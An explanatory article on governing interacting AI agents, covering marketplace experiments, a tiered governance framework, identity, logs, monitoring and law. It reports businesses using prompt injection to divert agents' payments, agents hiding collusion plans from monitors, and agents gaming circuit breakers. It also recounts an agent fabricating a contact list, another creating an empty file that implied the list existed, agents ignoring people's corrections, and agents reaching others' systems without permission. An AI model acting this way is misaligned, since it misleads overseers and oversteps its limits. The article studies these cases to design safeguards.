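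### First offers and false claims

One likely reason is that a longer list brings more early offers from unsuitable businesses. In a test of offer order, agents took the first offer 60% to 100% of the time, depending on the model and the market, and almost never took the third. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 took the first offer every time in some conditions.

Bansal and colleagues describe this as a 10- to 30-fold advantage for the fastest business, but the gap was sometimes smaller. GPT-4.1 agents looking for a contractor chose the first offer 60% of the time and the third 13.3%, a ratio of 4.5. Those percentages could come from 9 and 2 choices out of 15, a sample small enough that the exact ratios may be unreliable. The bias itself is harder to attribute to chance, because every model showed it.

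An agent's bias toward the first offer it receives harms the customer only when a better offer is on its way. In that case it also gives businesses the wrong incentive, because a restaurant gains more from replying faster than from lowering its price. A marketplace could remove the advantage of speed by holding all offers for, say, 30 seconds and then showing them together in random order. The random order would protect customers with weaker agents. The larger models showed little preference for any list position, but one small model, Qwen3-4B, picked the third of three identical restaurants 57% of the time.

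The researchers also let businesses cheat in their descriptions. Some claimed fake awards or invented reviews, and others warned of food poisoning at rival restaurants. The most aggressive used prompt injection, which is text written to make an agent treat it as an instruction. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted nearly all of these tactics. GPT-4.1 was almost as resistant, and so was Gemini 2.5 Flash except against the strongest injection. GPT-4o and two of the small open models were vulnerable to several tactics, and injections often diverted all of their payments to the cheating business. Such attacks also occur outside simulations. Reid and colleagues cite a count of 506 injection attempts in 72 hours on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents.

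Agents in the simulated market do not learn from past transactions, and a restaurant that invents a Michelin award never loses a returning customer. Repeated dealing could discourage such lies, or it could teach sellers to keep prices high together. Bansal and colleagues acknowledge that their market is static and suggest adding learning and repeated dealing. For now, they recommend that agents assist people rather than replace them in high-stakes transactions.

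AI agents have begun to take part in real purchases, though mostly on only one side of the deal. In January 2026, Mastercard launched a service in Australia that lets some cardholders authorise an AI agent to buy things for them. The shop and the banks involved can each see that an agent made the purchase. Agents from the company Pactum negotiate with Walmart's suppliers within set limits, but the suppliers still use people. Reid and colleagues consulted firms in mid-2026 and found that few had deliberately connected their agents, even within one business. Magentic Marketplace therefore models trade with agents on both sides, which hardly exists yet.

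### Who can act

The operator of a marketplace can impose a waiting period on offers because every agent trades through its system. In other settings, there may be no one with that power. Reid and colleagues, at Australia's Gradient Institute, based their framework for the Australian government on this difference. They call its three tiers singular governance, federated governance and open environments.

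| Tier | Who can act | Controls that remain |
|---|---|---|
| One organisation governs every agent | That organisation, over the whole system | Fixed message formats, permissions, complete logs, shutdown, tests of the whole system |
| Several organisations share agreed rules | Each over its own agents, and the platform or agreement over what passes between them | Common vocabulary, checked identities, joined logs, cooling-off periods, market-wide monitoring, joint tests |
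| No common authority | Each over its own agents, and volunteers over shared standards | Few permissions, distrust of strangers, spending caps, voluntary identity standards |

Agents can fail to work well together even when one operator controls all of them. In 2025, four agents in AI Village, a public experiment run by the non-profit Sage, were organising an event when OpenAI's o3 model made up a list of 93 contacts. Another agent, running on Claude Sonnet, was asked to look up the list and created an empty file with a name that suggested it held the contacts. The others took the file as proof that the list existed and spent four days searching for it, although people repeatedly told them it didn't exist. Using models from different companies was not enough to prevent the error. A label showing who had made the file, and from what source, might have helped, and the operator could have required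 one without asking anyone's permission.

A single organisation can also make its agents exchange forms instead of free text. If an employee asks for a flight to Sydney and the departure airport field is empty, the booking agent stops and asks for it. Forms are less reliable between firms, because the seller may read a field called "deadline" as the day of dispatch while the buyer reads it as the day of arrival. Neither firm can impose its meaning on the other, so they have to agree on one.

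On the open internet, a firm can give its agent so few tools and permissions that a hostile counterparty gains little by deceiving it, which suits a customer service desk. Alternatively, it can let the agent do more but deal only with agents that follow the same voluntary standards, though the infrastructure for checking whether they do is still immature.

A firm can also end up in a different tier without deciding to. If it builds a service agent for human customers and a customer sends an AI agent instead, the firm's agent has to deal with an agent that the firm hasn't tested and doesn't control.

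### The server purchase

Reid and colleagues illustrate the middle tier with an invented purchase of server hardware. A company lets its procurement agent spend up to $20,000 in an online marketplace where suppliers also use agents. Technical problems stretch the negotiation over several days. Meanwhile, a manager realises that the limit should have been $10,000 and corrects it in the company's access system. But the agent checked its authority only once, at the start, and it closes a deal for more than $10,000.

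If one company had run both agents, it could simply have cancelled the order. Here the supplier may already have set the hardware aside, so the buyer has to go through the marketplace's dispute process.

The buyer could have prevented this on its own by having the agent recheck its limit just before committing, or ask a person to confirm. The marketplace could have added a cooling-off period for both sides. The supplier could have done little, because nothing in the negotiation showed that the limit had changed.

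### How the tools work

Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, argue that agents need shared systems outside themselves, much as websites rely on HTTPS, which lets a browser check which site it has reached. These systems would trace actions to someone responsible, shape how agents interact, and detect and repair harm. Many of the tools that Reid and colleagues describe do the same things.

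**Identity.** An agent signs its messages with a secret digital key, and a registry lists the matching public key with the name of the firm that answers for the agent. Anyone can then check that a message came from that firm's agent. The registry can also show when many agents have the same owner. Researchers found only about 17,000 human owners for the more than 1.5 million agents on Moltbook, an average of about 88 agents each. If a reputation score counts endorsements, one owner can raise the scores of dozens of agents by having them recommend each other.

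A signed credential can also show what the agent may do. If the server buyer's credential had expired after 24 hours, the agent would have needed a new one, stating the $10,000 limit, before closing the deal. But a supplier that can read the limit knows how much it can ask for. Cryptographic methods can prove that a price is within the limit without revealing it. Identity checks, such as "know your agent" checks in finance, still show only whom to hold responsible, not how the agent will behave.

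**Signed logs.** Each firm records what its own agents send, receive and do, and signs the records. If each message has a number that both firms record, an investigator can match the two logs and see where they differ. Each record can also contain a digital fingerprint of the one before it, so that the fingerprints no longer match if someone deletes or changes an entry. A signature proves that the firm vouched for a record, which makes it harder for the firm to change its account later, but the record may still be false.

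Investigators can use logs to trace the server purchase to a single outdated permission. Logs help less when many reasonable actions combine into harm, as in a price spiral, because even a complete record contains no single mistake that caused the harm.

A cooling-off period gives people time to catch an error, but agents can exploit it. An agent that needs one server could order it from five suppliers, compare prices again the next day and cancel four of the orders. Meanwhile, the suppliers would have held five servers for one customer. A small cancellation fee would discourage this. The marketplace could waive the fee for genuine mistakes, but someone would have to decide which cancellations qualified.

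**Monitoring and circuit breakers.** A marketplace can see patterns that no single participant can, such as sellers raising their prices in step. Reid and colleagues suggest that it could then suspend the sellers' agents automatically. Suspending them on price data alone would be risky, because higher wholesale costs can make honest sellers raise prices on the same day. Slowing repricing while someone investigates would be safer. The marketplace could also check the agents' written reasoning for plans to match prices, but if owners train their agents to avoid being caught, the agents may learn to keep such plans out of the text.

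Reid and colleagues want to keep the triggers secret for circuit breakers that protect shared resources, so that agents cannot game them. Stock exchanges publish their triggers, which lets traders check that a halt followed the rules. Publishing the triggers seems better where a halt costs people money, even if some agents learn to stay just below the threshold. It is unclear who would have the legal protection to order a general halt when a failure spreads across several platforms.

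In **joint testing**, firms run their agents together in a copy of the market before using them in the real one. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI and Governance* recommends tests with several interacting agents. With 20 firms, there are 190 possible pairs of agents and 1,140 groups of three. If each firm changes its model twice a year and retests it with the other 19 agents each time, the pairs alone need 760 tests a year, so a marketplace would have to select the riskiest combinations. A firm that doesn't know its future counterparties can test against invented ones, but the result depends on how closely they resemble the real ones.

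### Proposals and binding law

The Cooperative AI Foundation's *New Memo* (September 2026) summarises proposals from a workshop that the foundation held with the Brookings Institution, a US think tank. They fall under five verbs:

- Identify: give agents standard IDs and keep registries of models.
- Evaluate: test how agents behave with other systems, including whether they collude.
- Monitor: watch continuously and contain problems automatically.
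- Report: collect incidents before they grow into wider failures.
- Incentivise: use liability, insurance and purchasing standards to reward careful behaviour.

A single marketplace is least able to carry out the last two actions alone. Companies rarely publish failures they discover internally, and an insurer cannot price a risk without knowing how often it occurs. Deciding who is best placed to carry out each action is harder, and the foundation announced a seminar on that question, *When AI Agents Meet*.

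Tech Policy Press' *A Wakeup Call for Governance of Multiagent AI Interactions* also favours registries, system IDs and central incident reporting, and looks to maritime law as a model for international cooperation. However, shipowners can register a vessel in a country with lenient rules, and agent owners could do the same if every registry were given equal recognition.

None of these proposals is binding, and neither is Reid and colleagues' framework. The department that paid for it states that publishing the framework does not commit the government to any course of action.

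The EU AI Act contains few rules on interactions between agents. Providers of high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, must make them as resilient as possible to errors that arise from interaction with people or other systems. Providers must also monitor these systems after sale and, where relevant, analyse how they interact with other AI systems. An amendment postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027, and for some systems to August 2028. An agent that buys servers or books restaurants would usually not count as high-risk. The Act also requires providers to ensure that people know when they are dealing with an AI system, but this duty does not require one agent to identify itself to another.

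Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in January 2026. The voluntary framework advises firms to limit an agent's risks in advance, keep people accountable, build in technical controls and help users act responsibly. Reid and colleagues list it among guides to governing single agents, although some of its advice also applies to groups of agents, such as tracking where data came from as it passes between them.

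General contract law already binds firms that use agents. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every US state has adopted, two electronic agents can form a contract even if no person has reviewed the terms. A firm whose agent orders servers would therefore probably have to honour the deal if the supplier had no reason to doubt the agent's authority.

Firms have also had little success blaming the software. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline's chatbot had wrongly told a passenger that he could claim a bereavement discount after his trip. The airline argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A tribunal in British Columbia disagreed and ordered the airline to pay about C$812. The ruling concerned one chatbot and one person, and it does not bind other courts, but there is no obvious reason the outcome would change if the passenger had sent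 an agent.

| Measure | Binding? | Effect on interacting agents |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act's high-risk duties | Yes, but not until December 2027 or August 2028 | Resilience and some monitoring, for a limited set of systems |
| Contract law | Yes | Can hold a firm to a deal that its agent made |
| Marketplace terms | Yes, for members | Can require identity, logs, delays and joint tests |
| Singapore's framework | No | Good practice for firms that use agents |
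| The memo and Reid and colleagues' framework | No | Options for firms, marketplaces and governments |

Liability works well for the server purchase because one firm made an identifiable mistake and could have avoided it cheaply. Where no firm made such a mistake, specific laws cover only a few cases, such as shared pricing software. Most of the tools in the middle tier would therefore come from marketplace terms. Marketplace operators could adopt these tools without waiting for a legislature, but an operator that earns a fee on every sale has little reason to slow sales down.

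### Objections to building the tools now

Agent identities and shared logs could reveal what people buy, whom they deal with and how they bargain. A marketplace might use this information for advertising or to compete with its sellers. Collecting rival sellers' pricing plans in one place to monitor for collusion also creates the kind of confidential data pool that the US government objected to in RealPage's rent software.

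Firms can reduce this exposure by keeping their logs in-house and depositing only the fingerprints. In a dispute, they would disclose the relevant entries, and the fingerprints would show whether anyone had altered them. This works for investigating single deals, but market-wide monitoring needs current data from every firm. An independent body with no sales of its own would be a safer holder of that data than the marketplace. No logging rule prevents agents from leaking secrets in conversation, for instance by revealing one client's schedule while explaining to another why a meeting has to move.

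Vendor lock-in is a related worry. If Microsoft's, Amazon's and Google's agents use incompatible identity systems, a firm may have to buy all its agents from its largest customer's vendor. Magentic Marketplace shows that the technical side can be open, since any program that can register, read the list of available actions and send requests can take part, whether or not it uses a language model. Establishing trust across vendors is harder. Let's Encrypt solved a similar problem for websites by issuing free HTTPS certificates, but Reid and colleagues found no equivalent for agents and nobody with the standing and money to build one. Governments could fund such a service without choosing a vendor.

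Fixed costs take up a larger share of a small firm's revenue. If identity checks, logs and tests cost $50,000 a year, that is 5% of revenue for a firm with sales of $1 million and 0.005% for one with sales of $1 billion. The marketplace could provide shared tools for all its members and require the expensive ones only above a certain transaction size. Small firms may also benefit most from market-wide protection. In Bansal and colleagues' experiment, two of the small open models that a firm might choose to save money were among the easiest to manipulate. A marketplace that screened descriptions for injections would protect firms that can't afford a better model.

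It is also fair to question writing rules before the harm is known. Few firms connect their agents to those of others, and a rule designed around the models of 2025 could force firms to guard against weaknesses that newer models no longer have. But the danger isn't purely hypothetical, because in 2026 agents under test reached other organisations' systems without permission. Reid and colleagues add that shared infrastructure is cheaper to build before agents are widespread. This is a good argument for agent identities, logs and incident reports, which are useful whatever goes wrong and provide the evidence needed for later rules. It is a weaker argument for automatic suspensions, because a wrong threshold could shut honest sellers out of their market.

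Hardly anyone has tested these controls on real agents with different owners. Reid and colleagues present theirs as options, not proven remedies, and take some of them from financial markets and computer security, where conditions differ. Researchers could first test several of the controls in Magentic Marketplace. They could run the same customers and businesses with and without a 30-second wait for offers, then compare welfare, including the businesses' profits. A real marketplace could then give a random half of agent-made orders a one-hour cooling-off period and count how many mistaken purchases buyers caught, how many good orders they cancelled because a cheaper offer had appeared, and how much stock sellers reserved for orders that were later cancelled.
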